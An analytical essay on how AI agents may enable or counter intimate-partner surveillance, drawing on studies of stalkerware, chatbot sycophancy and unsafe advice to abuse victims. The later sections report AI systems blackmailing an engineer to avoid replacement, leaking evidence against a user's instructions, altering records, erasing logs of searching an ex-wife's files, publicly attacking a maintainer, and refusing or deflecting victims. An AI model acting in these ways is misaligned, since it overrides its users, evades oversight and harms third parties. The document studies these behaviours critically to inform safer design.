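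It helps when people can see that they are being monitored, but that doesn't make the monitoring voluntary. When a woman whom Franks calls Caitlin was pregnant, her partner persuaded her to install Life360, a popular family location app, telling her it was for her safety. He then tracked all her movements. If she wasn't where he expected, she had to send him photographs of where she was or show him receipts from the shops. If she didn't, he stopped speaking to her or became violent.

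In Caitlin's case, protection turned into coercion without any AI. Life360 only showed him a map, and he made the demands himself. An AI agent with a similar instruction could notice the discrepancy itself and message her to ask for an explanation.

### Newer figures

Refuge, the largest specialist domestic-abuse charity in the UK, received 967 referrals to its technology and economic abuse team between April 2025 and March 2026, up 78% from 542 a year earlier. Part of this rise comes from economic abuse, such as forcing a partner to take on debt. But referrals in which survivors reported no economic abuse also rose 61%, from 344 to 553. These figures cover one charity's cases and can grow because more people have heard of the service, so they don't measure what share of the population is affected.

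Reports from the charity Refuge also suggest that abusers are using a wider range of devices. Refuge has seen people use smart glasses to record survivors secretly, and health trackers to follow their location or access their fertility data. A survivor it calls Mina left her smartwatch behind when she fled. Her abuser used the cloud accounts linked to the watch to find her emergency accommodation, and a private investigator he hired later tracked her to her next refuge.

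It's harder to tell whether stalkerware itself is still spreading. Gen Digital, which makes antivirus products, told Franks that stalkerware had increased by 239% worldwide between 2020 and 2023. *Thwart Me If You Can* (Jadhav, Bao and Bindschaedler, 2025) cites a report by another security company, Kaspersky, that counted just over 31,000 affected people in 2023. Such counts are probably far too low, since a security company sees little of what happens on phones without its software. The Coalition Against Stalkerware's *EFF and AV-Comparatives* (2025) notes that a 2025 detection test included slightly fewer stalkerware apps than earlier tests. The article suggests that regulators' attention may have helped, but also that people may have switched to Bluetooth trackers.

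In September 2025, the testing firm AV-Comparatives and the digital rights group EFF tried 13 Android security products on 17 stalkerware apps. CyberInsider's *Android's default security tool fails to detect most stalkerware apps* reports that one product detected all 17, four detected 94%, and Google Play Protect, which comes with Android, detected 53%. Detection has improved since 2021, but the test did not cover ordinary dual-use apps, where the 2018 study found the larger gap in detection.

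AV-Comparatives' *Stalkerware Test 2025* (2025) warns that deleting a tracking app may alert the abuser, and recommends that products give the user an informed choice. This applies to the woman whose former partner has threatened her. If her agent finds a tracker on her phone and removes it without asking, he may realize she knows, possibly before she has somewhere safe to go.

### What changes when the tool is an agent

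A tracking app shows the same location whether the person viewing it is caring or controlling. An agent can also consider the request, the reason given and how often the user has asked before. It could in principle recognize a pattern that no scan of an app's code would reveal, although most of its information still comes from the user.

An agent also can't assume that whoever is logged in is the person it was set up to protect. Many of the abusers Freed and colleagues describe had the victim's password because she had shared it, they had guessed it, or they had forced her to reveal it. At least 16 participants described abusers going through a victim's phone when she wasn't looking. If the phone has an agent on it, the abuser may be able to read everything she has asked it, including how to find a shelter. A full record of an agent's actions is a sensible safeguard for someone like Matt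 Robb, whose agent gave a stranger his address, but it could put an abuse victim in danger. This is an inference from research on older technology, and the studies above don't document a case involving an agent.

The same access could greatly help a user who is being abused. One participant in the New York study described victims receiving more than 200 text messages a day, and nine survivors said their abusers had found and deleted the evidence they'd collected. An agent could save and date those messages where the abuser can't reach them. Better advice would also help. Jadhav and colleagues cite research showing that abusers easily find detailed guides online, while survivors often find inaccurate advice they can't act on.

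Agents might make partner surveillance more common by removing the skill and effort it used to take, but the evidence that lack of skill was an obstacle is mixed. Forum users traded advice on avoiding detection, and Mina's abuser paid an investigator, so some people evidently wanted help. Jadhav and colleagues analyzed 8,428 samples of Android stalkerware and found some apps that contained only installation instructions, which suggests that some customers couldn't manage alone. Yet the New York study shows that someone who shares a home and a phone plan with the victim often needs no special skill. Money wasn't much of an obstacle either, since the 11 apps that Maier and colleagues had to buy cost between €23 and €60.

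Technical obstacles alone have also done little to stop stalkerware. Jadhav and colleagues found that its developers had adapted to Android's newer privacy restrictions with little loss of function. Of 335 samples built for Android 11 or later, 136 could still log calls, despite a change meant to limit access to phone numbers. The samples date from 2022 or earlier, so the study doesn't cover Android 14's stricter controls.

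A tracking app collects data, but somebody still has to look at it, and reading a partner's messages every night takes time and attention. An agent could read them all, compare them with the calendar and photos, and report only what seems odd. Someone who installs a hidden app on a partner's phone also knows that he is spying and has a chance to reconsider. If he instead tells an agent to make sure she's safe, he may never face that choice, because the agent decides on its own to check where she is.

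None of these studies tests whether people with agents monitor their partners more, and research on other kinds of abuse is mixed. In *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders Across the Trust & Safety Landscape* (2026), professionals who work against online abuse reported that generative AI had made it easier and cheaper to cause harm, and they expected it to attract new offenders. Their views are informed opinion, mainly about scams and fake sexual images. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), a study of cybercrime forums, gives more reason for skepticism. It found signs that AI tools were useful for romance fraud but not necessarily transformative, and that developers' safeguards still made it somewhat harder to produce fake nude images. However, it appeared in March 2026, before Meta and OpenAI began selling their agents to the public.

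If the inference about effort is right, the effect should be largest for couples who live together. An agent can search only what its user's accounts and devices can reach, and in a shared home that may include a joint calendar, a doorbell camera and years of photos. A former partner who has lost access to these would gain much less from an agent, unless he still had one of her passwords. Services like Refuge could start to test this by recording whether an agent was involved in each case and whose account it used.

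## How AI models respond when control is described as care

When a man asks his agent to track his partner because he's worried about her, the agent usually has only his word for it. Friends and counselors also hear one side, but a friend may know the partner, and a counselor learns to listen for what a client leaves out. The usual way of training AI models instead pushes them to agree with the speaker. *Invisible No More* (McGlynn, McDermott and colleagues, 2026), a Durham and Swansea universities study of chatbots and violence against women, explains that preference training favors the answers people rate highly. Since people tend to reward agreement, the model learns to agree even when agreeing is inaccurate or harmful, which researchers call sycophancy. McGlynn and colleagues add that instructions alone can't remove it, and that it can return when developers change other parts of the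 training.

In a dispute between partners, a sycophantic AI model favors the partner who is using it. The other partner is not in the conversation and cannot correct it. *Agentic Relationship Harm* (Tan, Igarashi and Echizen, 2026) cites an article in *Science* whose title includes the finding that sycophantic AI "decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence".

McGlynn and colleagues mention tests in which AI models gave the same answers to requests for help with stalking whether the user expressed curiosity, affection or a clear intention to stalk. The models helped even users who were open about their aim, which suggests that expressions of affection alone don't explain why they helped.

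Some users who sound like victims may be abusers. For *When Technically Plausible Advice Is Unsafe*, Tabassum, Dandekar and colleagues (2026) extracted questions about technology-enabled abuse from a Reddit forum on stalking. They kept 2,797 questions from victims and set aside 242, about 8%, from posts that seemed to seek help with abusing someone. A language model made this split from the text alone, so it would have missed a stalker who posed convincingly as a victim.

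### Writing his justification for him

*The Domestic Unprotected Zone* (Lyu, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch, 2026) tested whether AI systems would write a first-person justification for the digital abuse of a woman. Each request combined one of five relationships, from wife to stranger, with one of four kinds of abuse: sharing intimate images, tracking or monitoring, repeated sexual messages, and threats. It also stated whether she had ever consented and how she had reacted, from falling silent to blocking the man or consulting a lawyer. Each of the 320 combinations was worded five ways, so every system received 1,600 requests.

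Four of the six systems (Mistral Small, DeepSeek Chat, Qwen 3 Next and Gemini 3 Flash) refused fewer than 1% of the requests. ChatGPT 5.2 refused 91.1%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 96.6%.

The justifications resembled those that abusive men give themselves. In 1957, Sykes and Matza described five "techniques of neutralization", by which offenders deny responsibility, deny the injury, deny that there is a real victim, condemn their critics or appeal to a higher loyalty. Later research found the same techniques among men who abuse their partners, some of whom present the abuse as a sign of commitment. Lyu and colleagues point out that the theory assumed a man had to work out his own excuses, but a chatbot can now write them for him whenever he likes.

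Claude's failures are most relevant to the man who says he is worried. Of the 54 justifications it wrote, 37 concerned tracking or monitoring, and 43 came with a warning. In those 43, Claude typically began by acknowledging that the behavior was wrong or possibly illegal, then recast it as communication, transparency or care within a committed relationship, and ended with the justification the user had requested. Lyu and colleagues count such answers as failures, which seems right, because the man can delete the warning and send the rest. If only justifications without a warning count as failures, Claude's failure rate drops from 3.4% to 0.7%.

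The test was easier than real life in that every request gave the model facts a real user would probably leave out, such as the woman's objections. It may also have been harder in some ways, because the researchers used the companies' developer interfaces without the background instructions that consumer apps usually add. The apps might therefore refuse more often. The researchers also tested only writing, and a model that writes an excuse for tracking someone might still refuse to track her, while one that refuses to write the excuse might track her.

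### How much the word "wife" matters

The two systems that usually refused wrote justifications much more often for some relationships between the woman and the user than for others. The table shows how many each system wrote out of 320 requests per relationship.

| Relationship | ChatGPT 5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Wife or live-in partner | 49 (15.3%) | 30 (9.4%) |
| Long-term partner | 61 (19.1%) | 13 (4.1%) |
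| Former partner | 7 (2.2%) | 7 (2.2%) |
| Someone he is dating or pursuing | 14 (4.4%) | 3 (0.9%) |
| Stranger | 11 (3.4%) | 1 (0.3%) |

Lyu and colleagues then isolated the effect with 300 pairs of requests that differed only in a few words, such as "my wife" in one and "a stranger" in the other. ChatGPT wrote 4.4 times as many justifications when the woman was a partner, and Claude wrote 10.8 times as many.

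The researchers deliberately drew more of the pairs behind these ratios from the kinds of scenario in which they had already seen failures, because a scenario that a model always refuses can't show the label's effect. This makes an effect easier to detect, but the ratios don't show how much the label matters in an average scenario, let alone how often real users get such texts. Lyu and colleagues also don't report the number of failures behind each ratio.

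The original 1,600 requests provide a check on the result from the pairs because they cover every scenario equally. In these requests, ChatGPT wrote justifications about five times as often for current partners as for strangers (17.2% against 3.4%), which is close to the result from the pairs. Claude's ratio was about 21, but only one of its justifications involved a stranger, and a second would have halved the ratio. The direction of the effect is convincing for both systems, but its size for Claude is very uncertain. Even these balanced figures aren't rates for the general public, since nobody knows how often people make each kind of request.

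ChatGPT treated people labeled "former partner" much like strangers, so the weakness is mainly in current relationships, where an agent is also likely to have the most access.

ChatGPT wrote the justification more often when a long-term partner had resisted more strongly. It did so in 1 of 80 cases when she had explicitly told the man to stop, but in 21 of 80 when she had gone further and blocked him, reported him or consulted a lawyer. This is worrying because, as McGlynn and colleagues note, women face the greatest risk of serious violence when they try to leave. Claude did much better, with one failure in 400 requests across all relationships at this higher level of resistance.

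Lyu and colleagues compare the overall pattern to legal scholar Elizabeth Schneider's 1991 argument that institutions treated violence at home as a private matter and so set a higher bar for intervening. They suggest that stories about couples in the training text may mix harmful and harmless behavior so closely that models struggle to separate them, or that words like "wife" may carry associations with reconciliation and legitimate authority. Their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

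There may also be a more innocent cause. Many couples share their locations willingly, whereas hardly anyone has a good reason to track a stranger. A model that has learned this will be less likely to treat partner tracking as suspicious, which would fit the fact that Claude's failures were concentrated in monitoring. This doesn't excuse the failures, because the requests made clear that the woman hadn't freely agreed or was resisting.

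The researchers ran these tests on December 21, 2025, so the results describe models that are almost a year old. They tested only in English. They also didn't compare the results with other kinds of coercion, so the same label might also weaken refusals to help coerce someone such as a brother or a business partner.

### Reminders and corrections

Lyu and colleagues also added a short preamble to one version of each scenario. It placed the request under the European Union's 2024 directive on violence against women and warned that any text supporting such abuse would count as harmful. With this preamble, the six systems refused 1,918 of 1,920 requests, so even the most permissive ones could recognize the abuse when prompted to look for it.

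The researchers tested the preamble only on harmful requests, so this result doesn't show that it is a good safeguard. A system that refused everything connected with abuse, including a victim's questions, would have scored just as well.

Criticism after the fact had little lasting effect. When the researchers told a system that its answer was harmful, it agreed every time. But when they sent the original requests again in new sessions the same day, Claude and ChatGPT repeated about 96% of their failures. A week later, Claude repeated all 54 and ChatGPT 140 of 142. This is unsurprising, since criticizing a model in a chat doesn't change the model. The consistency of the failures is more useful to know, because a man who gets his justification once can probably get it again.

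An agent with long-term memory might behave differently. It could remember the correction, but it would also remember months of his version of events.

### The same topic from two sides

In Lyu and colleagues' experiment, a good model should ignore a change in the relationship. But it should respond to a change in the user's role, because someone who wants to isolate a person and someone who fears being isolated may ask about much the same things. Tan and colleagues call a test of this ability role-sensitive. They wrote 110 prompts, half from the perspective of someone who wants to manipulate another person and half from the perspective of someone being manipulated. The topics included secrecy, emotional dependence, false identities, and moving a conversation to a private app.

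A simple refusal rate can be misleading, because a model that refused all 110 prompts would look perfectly safe on the attackers' half while helping none of the victims.

Tan and colleagues tested a small open model, Llama 3.2, in the agent software OpenClaw, with simulated tools and no internet access. A second model, GPT-4o-mini, judged the answers. The agent gave harmful help in 69% of the attackers' cases and 2% of the victims' cases. Adding a general safety instruction reduced the attackers' figure only to 60%. Some answers became gentler in tone but still served the manipulative aim.

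The researchers then added a filter designed for relationship harm, and harmful help fell to 0%. The judge scored each of the agent's answers for harmful assistance and for help with a longer manipulative plan, and labeled tactics such as isolation. If either score reached 2 out of 3, or the judge found a high-risk tactic, the filter replaced the answer with a brief refusal and a suggestion to communicate respectfully.

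That zero is weaker evidence than it looks because the same judge decided which answers to block and then counted the harmful ones that remained, so it was almost certain to find none. The filter left the victims' answers unchanged only because the researchers had identified the victims' prompts for it, and it skipped those. A real agent doesn't get this information, and a dangerous user has a strong reason to misstate their role.

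Two further checks are more encouraging. Without the role labels, the filter blocked 38 of the 55 answers to attackers and only one of the 55 to victims. That victim had asked whether it was manipulative of a chat partner to say that nobody else understood them. The agent explained the tactic in detail, and the filter misclassified the explanation as an attempt to use it. A second judge, GPT-5.4, also rated no answers as harmful after filtering. However, the general safety instruction cut harmful help by half in GPT-5.4's ratings, but by only about an eighth in the first judge's.

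People also found these judgments hard. Three annotators labeled 60 answers, and on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.90 on whether an answer was a refusal but only 0.49 on whether it was harmful. Advice on winning back someone who has become distant could be kind or predatory depending on facts that don't appear in the text, and a confident verdict from an automated judge doesn't resolve that ambiguity.

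The study also does not show how the filter would handle a man who sincerely believes he is the injured party, or who pretends to be. Filters are one of several possible designs, and this one checked only text. It was not used to stop an agent from sending a message or looking up a location.

### When the chatbot applies the pressure

A chatbot can also put pressure on the person using it. McGlynn and colleagues compare the behavior of some companion chatbots, designed for friendship or romance, with warning signs of domestic abuse. They cite a Harvard Business School analysis of 1,200 farewell messages on six companion platforms. When users said they were leaving, 37% of the replies used emotional manipulation, such as guilt, neediness or ignoring the goodbye. One app, Flourish, was built for well-being and did none of this, so the technology doesn't make manipulation unavoidable.

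They also discuss Adam Raine, an American teenager who took his own life after months of conversations with ChatGPT. In one exchange they quote, the chatbot told him it was wise, for now, to avoid opening up to his mother about his pain. It presented this as concern for him, but it kept him away from someone who might have helped.

The comparison with abusive partners has limits. A companion app that tries to stop users from leaving probably does so because its makers want people to keep using it, and an email assistant has less reason to behave this way. But isolation is part of coercive control, and a protective agent could encourage it even with good intentions, for example by repeatedly warning a user about her friends.

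There is little research on this. McGlynn and colleagues reviewed more than 2,300 studies and found only 12 that addressed chatbots and violence against women and girls. Half of those were about a single companion app, Replika, and nine relied on data from 2023 or earlier.

### Unsafe advice for people in danger

A refusal would not give the woman whose former partner has threatened her what she needs. *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues, 2026) examined the answers she might get from chatbots. The researchers put questions from Reddit, Quora and earlier research to GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two chatbots for abuse survivors, Ruth and Aimee. The National Domestic Violence Hotline in the US recommends Ruth.

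The systems tried to answer every question, so the study is evidence of bad advice rather than refusal. Experts checked 268 answers to victims' questions and found that 86% were inaccurate, incomplete or unsafe in some way, though that figure includes fairly minor omissions. The share of answers they judged unsafe is more alarming, ranging from 54% for GPT-4o to 74% for Aimee. The specialized chatbots did no better overall than the general ones.

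Much of the bad advice would be reasonable against an ordinary hacker. The systems suggested a VPN, which hides a device's network address, in 21 cases where the problem was spyware, a hijacked account or online harassment. A VPN doesn't stop any of these. They suggested securing the home Wi-Fi in 19 cases, including some where the abuser lived in the home and probably knew the password.

The most frequent safety problems were missing warnings. Answers should have cautioned the victim against alerting the abuser before she had collected evidence in 88 cases, and explained that changing a password or removing an app might make him more dangerous in 80. GPT-4o and Claude omitted these warnings even though the researchers had told them that the user was a victim and that her safety came first. Both models are now old, and the researchers didn't test longer conversations, in which a model could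 ask about the user's circumstances.

Prakash and colleagues also surveyed 114 people who had experienced this kind of abuse. Each read five answers and rated how confident they would feel about following the advice and how difficult it would be. They felt at least somewhat confident in 72% of ratings for Ruth and more than 87% for Claude and Aimee. In their comments, however, fear that the advice would make the abuse worse came up 72 times, and complaints that an answer was overwhelming came up 71 times. One participant thought getting a separate phone plan would be hard because their spouse paid the bills and would want to know why they needed it.

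The survivors gave Aimee the best average ratings, although the experts had found its answers unsafe most often. The survivors also rated the answers that the experts considered flawless no differently from the rest, though there were only 22 of these. Survivors know things about their own lives that experts don't, so the two groups may have been judging different qualities. But the disagreement is a problem for any developer who trains a model on users' approval, because even a victim's sincere approval doesn't show that the advice is safe.

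The risk is greater when an agent can act on its own advice. In the survey, people's hesitation was a last safeguard, because someone who feared her partner's reaction could read the advice and do nothing. An agent that acted without asking would remove that safeguard.

All four systems also answered some questions that seemed to come from abusers, and Ruth and Aimee answered about two-thirds of them. The introduction given to GPT-4o and Claude described the user as a victim for these questions too. The study therefore also tested, apparently unintentionally, what can happen when an abuser claims to be the victim.

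### Victims who meet refusal or doubt

In September 2025, Tabassum and colleagues put 50 questions from victims to GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the survivor chatbots Ruth and HopeChat. Of the 250 answers, 19.6% contained advice that could increase the danger or destroy evidence. For instance, Claude, GPT and Ruth recommended unblocking an abuser on Facebook to recover old messages, without addressing the risk of renewed contact. Only 16.8% of the answers covered everything essential.

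A victim who avoided chatbots could still get bad advice. The researchers found damaging guidance in 17.3% of the relevant webpages from Google and 13.3% of the relevant Reddit discussions. These percentages leave out irrelevant results, so they aren't strictly comparable with the one for chatbots.

HopeChat came closest to turning victims away. It declined to answer questions about stalking and harassment that didn't explicitly mention domestic violence, and more than half of its answers contained no substantive technical guidance. It appeared to give unsafe advice less often partly because it gave so little specific advice. It also told one user that an ex-partner might find her new account "especially if you haven't taken steps to protect your privacy", which shifts part of the blame to her.

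Asked about hidden cameras or trackers, Claude first suggested that a feeling of being watched might reflect a mental-health condition, and only then addressed the safety concern. Some people who believe they are being watched are ill, but an abusive partner may well have already told the user that she is imagining things. Opening with the same suggestion makes his claim more believable.

Even measuring how often AI models refuse victims' questions can be hard. Tan and colleagues gave their agent 30 questions from victims who also showed signs of loneliness, anxiety or self-doubt. One automated judge classified 20% of the answers as refusals, while the other classified none as refusals.

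Making models more skeptical of their users would therefore fix only half of the problem. A model that doubted the worried man might also doubt the woman who has found a tracker in her car, since neither can prove anything in a chat. Training it to be more trusting would make it more likely to believe the man as well as the woman.

For many requests, though, the assistant doesn't need to decide who is telling the truth. Helping a user save threats they have received does a lot of good for a real victim and little harm if the user is lying. Tabassum and colleagues make a similar recommendation for victim support, that low-risk steps should come before any that an abuser would notice or the victim couldn't undo. The hardest requests are those where the useful answer is also the dangerous one. A woman who thinks her former partner is driving toward her house has an urgent reason to ask where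 he is, but a man hunting for a woman who has left him could ask the same question and give the same reason.

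## When the agent contacts, reports or threatens outsiders on its own initiative

Suppose the woman's agent sees her former partner on her doorbell camera at two in the morning. It could wake her. It could also text him to go away, phone her brother, call the police, post his name and photo to a neighborhood group, or threaten to send his messages to his employer unless he leaves.

An agent can delete a log of someone's movements, but it can't make a brother forget an accusation or call back a patrol car. Suppose a woman's home camera shows a man outside, and her agent decides on its own to contact someone. If it texts the man a threat, he will learn that she has a camera and is probably home, and the threat might well be a crime if a person made it. If it contacts her brother, he might drive over with a baseball bat. The police can at least look at the facts before they act, whereas nobody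 checks a post to a neighborhood group. If she had told the agent in advance to call the police when the man appeared, the call would carry out her decision. It's harder to say what the agent should do when nobody has told it.

### Reports and blackmail in simulated offices

Most of the evidence comes from simulated workplaces. The system card for Claude Opus 4, a safety report Anthropic published with the model in 2025, describes a test in which the model managed information for a fictional drug company and found plans to falsify clinical-trial data. Its instructions were to "act boldly in service of your values" and to follow its conscience even against normal procedures. After a simulated user asked a simple, loosely related question, the model emailed its findings to two federal health agencies and copied the news organization ProPublica before the user could step in.

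Anthropic also ran a classifier over 414 transcripts of automated audits, looking for surprising, high-impact actions that nobody had directly prompted. It found 58 for Claude Opus 4 (14%) and between 36 and 45 for three other Claude models. The count covers every kind of drastic action, and the auditors were trying to provoke trouble, so these figures aren't rates of reporting people to the authorities.

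In the blackmail test, Claude Opus 4 worked as an assistant at a fictional company, where emails implied that a new AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible for the replacement was having an affair. The researchers instructed it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. Even when the emails stated that the new system shared its values, the model threatened to reveal the affair in 84% of runs. The researchers had deliberately left it only two options, blackmail or accepting replacement. When it had other options, it strongly preferred to plead its case by email.

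Lynch and colleagues reported in June 2025 that models from across the industry took harmful actions in similar simulations, which also covered corporate espionage and a murder. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest blackmail rates, at 96%.

None of these tests gave a model the goal of protecting its user from a family member. The blackmailing models were protecting themselves or a business goal, and the model that emailed the health agencies was protecting patients. That model also had far better evidence than a household agent is likely to have, including an internal memo and the original trial data. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) is closer to family life because it varies the whistleblower's relationship to the wrongdoer, but the model only answers yes or no with a short reason and never has to send anything.

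### Newer models err in both directions

Lynch and colleagues write that Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests, but in their 2026 simulations newer models overstepped in other ways. In one simulation, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 worked on the laptop of a fictional founder who was closing his company and hiding from investors a $35,000 payment to himself. In one run, it helped him send a misleading notice, then found stronger evidence of the fraud and leaked it to the lawyer handling the closure. The founder told it to stop taking actions, but it later warned the investors while he was away.

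The same model altered company records in ways that could hide evidence against him in 13 of 20 runs. A user therefore couldn't predict whether it would cover up his wrongdoing or expose it. Lynch and colleagues deliberately searched for such failures, so the counts don't show how often they happen in normal use.

In another of their cases, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro searched the synced files of a user's ex-wife to build a dossier for the user's settlement, then erased the record of what it had done. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) reported a separate simulation in which Claude kept raising a safety concern after a fictional version of Anthropic's chief executive told it to stop, and also coached an employee on whistleblowing.

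Developers mostly tell their models not to do this. Lynch and colleagues quote OpenAI's Model Spec, which bars a model from "acting as an enforcer of laws or morality", and they read Claude's constitution as likewise favoring an objection or a refusal. Anthropic seems to have hardened its position. In 2025 it called the model's whistleblowing "perhaps appropriate in principle", but warned that it could go wrong if users gave the agent incomplete or misleading information. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 lists unprompted leaking and unsanctioned contact with third parties among its measures of misalignment.

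*Whistleblowing and the machine* (2026) argues, by contrast, that artificial agents should be able to blow the whistle, provided they do so on principled grounds, partly because legal protections around the world are weak. This argument has some force in a home, where a victim may be isolated and the agent may be the only witness. But a police officer who receives an agent's summary of a marriage may have little to check it against except the couple's own accounts, whereas a regulator who receives a company's documents can audit the company.

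### The agent that attacked a maintainer

At least one agent has put public pressure on a real person. In February 2026, an agent known as MJ Rathbun, running on the OpenClaw software, submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used charting library. After a volunteer maintainer rejected the code, the agent published a personal attack on him, which Lynch and colleagues describe as an attempt to coerce him into reversing the decision.

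Their brief account doesn't include the operator's instructions, so we can't tell whether the agent came up with the attack on its own, followed a general instruction to stand its ground, or did what its operator asked. The difference matters for assigning blame, but much less for the maintainer, who had to deal with the article either way.

The agent was not trying to protect anyone, and a rejected contribution is very different from a violent partner. The case is still relevant because the maintainer was entitled to refuse, and the agent treated the refusal as an obstacle. A partner who turns off location sharing is in much the same position, except that a household agent would have access to far more embarrassing information about her.

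As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published case of a household agent reporting a user's relative to the police on its own initiative.

### The duty to warn

American law has dealt with a similar problem in psychotherapy. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. He didn't name her, but the psychologist could easily have found out who she was. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain Poddar. They held him briefly, decided he was rational and released him after he promised to stay away from her. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, or her parents, and Poddar killed her about two months later.

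In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court ruled that Tatiana Tarasoff's parents could sue the therapists of the man who killed her. People ordinarily have no legal duty to warn a stranger about someone else's violence, but the court made an exception for therapists because of their special relationship with the patient. A therapist owes the person in danger a duty to take reasonable care to protect them, which may mean warning them, telling the police or doing something else.

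The duty begins when a therapist concludes that a patient presents a serious danger of violence, or when a therapist with the profession's ordinary skill would have concluded it. The court didn't specify how likely the violence must be. It accepted that violence is hard to predict, and it thought the lives saved by some warnings would justify others that proved unnecessary. It also wanted therapists to keep patients' confidences unless disclosure was necessary to avert the danger. California later narrowed therapists' liability to cases in which a patient has communicated a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim. Other states have different rules, and some permit a warning but don't require one.

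*Tarasoff* is a fairly good analogy when a user tells his agent that he's going to kill his partner. It fits poorly when a user says that her partner is dangerous, because the agent hasn't heard the threat from the person who made it. A therapist whose patient said this would normally help her get to safety and help her decide whether to involve the police, but wouldn't usually phone her partner's relatives.

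The case also shows that reporting a threat may not protect the victim. The campus police knew about Poddar, but Tarasoff didn't.

Justice William Clark objected in his dissent that people would avoid treatment, or hold back in it, if therapists might report them. Huxiu's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026), a Chinese article on a recent arrest, raises the same concern about chatbot users, who may censor themselves if they fear monitoring, making those who most need help harder to notice.

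### How companies refer threats to the police

According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), automated systems scan for signs of violence, and trained staff read what they flag in context, including the surrounding conversation and patterns over time. Potentially serious cases get a deeper investigation using structured criteria, and mental-health experts advise on the difficult ones. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate an "imminent and credible" risk of harm to others. It says its criteria are flexible because a user may never mention the target, means and timing of an attack. A separate process alerts parents about a teenager in acute distress.

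The US Stored Communications Act allows platforms to disclose user data in an emergency but does not require them to, as Huxiu explains, and it leaves much of the judgment to company policy.

In 2026 the procedure led to the arrest of a 25-year-old man in Florida, then an analyst at Goldman Sachs. USA Today reported the case on August 14, according to iFeng's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026). After a breakup in March, he began telling ChatGPT about his former girlfriend, including the places she often went. His messages soon turned into threats to rape and kill her. In one plan, he would wait with flowers in her gym's parking lot and, if she refused to take him back, shoot her and then himself.

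OpenAI reported him to the FBI, and in May federal agents gave two months of his messages to the county sheriff's office. Officers checked that the woman was safe. She told them he had been jealous and controlling, and that she had ended the relationship by phone because she feared his reaction. She had also kept screenshots of threatening messages he sent her directly. In August he pleaded guilty to three felonies, including aggravated stalking, and received eight years' probation, as IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Analyst Sentenced After OpenAI Reported His ChatGPT Plans* (2026) also reported.

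This is about as strong as the case for reporting gets. The threats were specific and in his own words, and her screenshots gave the police independent evidence. Even so, some of the details may have been false. According to *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026), he told ChatGPT that he had bought a rifle, a handgun and a shotgun, but his lawyer later said he owned no guns. The file that reached the sheriff also left out ChatGPT's replies, which could help an investigator judge whether a user was planning something, writing fiction or responding to encouragement.

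A later case is harder to assess. *Florida Woman Arrested Following Conversation With Claude That Allegedly Included ‘Threats’* (Dellinger, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic's automated monitoring flagged messages in which a woman in Bonita Springs, Florida, allegedly threatened to shoot up the local sheriff's office and said she had a new gun. Human reviewers alerted the police, who arrested her. She told officers that she used Claude like a diary. She faces up to 15 years in prison over words she may never have expected a person to read, but a reviewer who dismissed a real threat would have borne serious responsibility for the consequences.

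Companies also miss dangerous people or act too late. OpenAI told NPR that after the attack it had contacted law enforcement about the alleged Florida State University shooter's account (*Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting*, 2026).

Human review can fail too. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026) covers a lawsuit by a woman who says her former boyfriend used ChatGPT to write false clinical-style reports about her and sent them to her friends, family, colleagues and clients. Her complaint alleges that OpenAI's automated system deactivated his account in August 2025, and that a human reviewer restored it the next day without warning her. OpenAI told a newspaper that it was reviewing the filing and had suspended the relevant accounts, according to Futurism's *Stalker's Best Friend*.

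In that case a man still had to send the reports himself. An agent with access to his email and contacts could have written and sent them in one step, perhaps believing it was warning people about a dangerous woman.

### When the report is wrong

A false report can get someone killed. In December 2017 a police officer in Wichita, Kansas, shot and killed Andrew Finch at his front door after a hoax caller claimed that a man there had killed his father and was holding hostages. Most mistaken reports do far less harm, but even a polite visit from the police can lead to the loss of a job, a custody dispute or the neighbors' trust. If the person reported is actually a victim of abuse, the visit may also convince her that the police are on her abuser's side.

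In the earlier example of 1,000 partners, an agent that called the police after every flag would send them to 9 dangerous people and about 50 harmless ones. If a human reviewer read each case first, forwarded 90% of the dangerous ones and dismissed 80% of the harmless ones, the police would make about 18 visits, 8 to dangerous people and 10 to harmless ones. Review would raise the share of correct reports from 15% to 45%, but would miss roughly one more dangerous partner.

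These figures are illustrative, and they depend on the reviewer noticing things the detector didn't. A reviewer who saw only the agent's summary of the user's suspicions might do little better than the agent.

Review adds less for the woman whose former partner has threatened her. In the earlier example, 89% of warnings about people in his position were correct before review, and she might be killed during the delay. Huxiu reports that in the Florida case, the sheriff's office received the messages about six days before the arrest. A response in six days can be fast enough to stop a man who plans to act by the end of the month, but not one who is already at the door.

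### A company's report and an agent's report

OpenAI reported a user because of what he had typed himself, whereas a household agent would more often report somebody else, based on what its user had said and what it had inferred from messages and cameras. A jealous man could exploit this by telling his agent for weeks that his partner threatens the children. He could face prosecution if he made a false report himself, but if the agent made the call, he could say he had never asked it to.

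Newer models aren't immune to this. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepted unverifiable claims of authorization somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5.

A company also has employees whom a court can question about why they made a report. Those employees can be wrong, and their incentives may be bad, since a company may prefer not to report its customers before a scandal and may report too many after one. OpenAI lets users appeal enforcement decisions such as bans, though an appeal can't undo a police visit. When an agent sends a report itself, no employee reviews it, and thousands of copies of the same model could make the same mistake.

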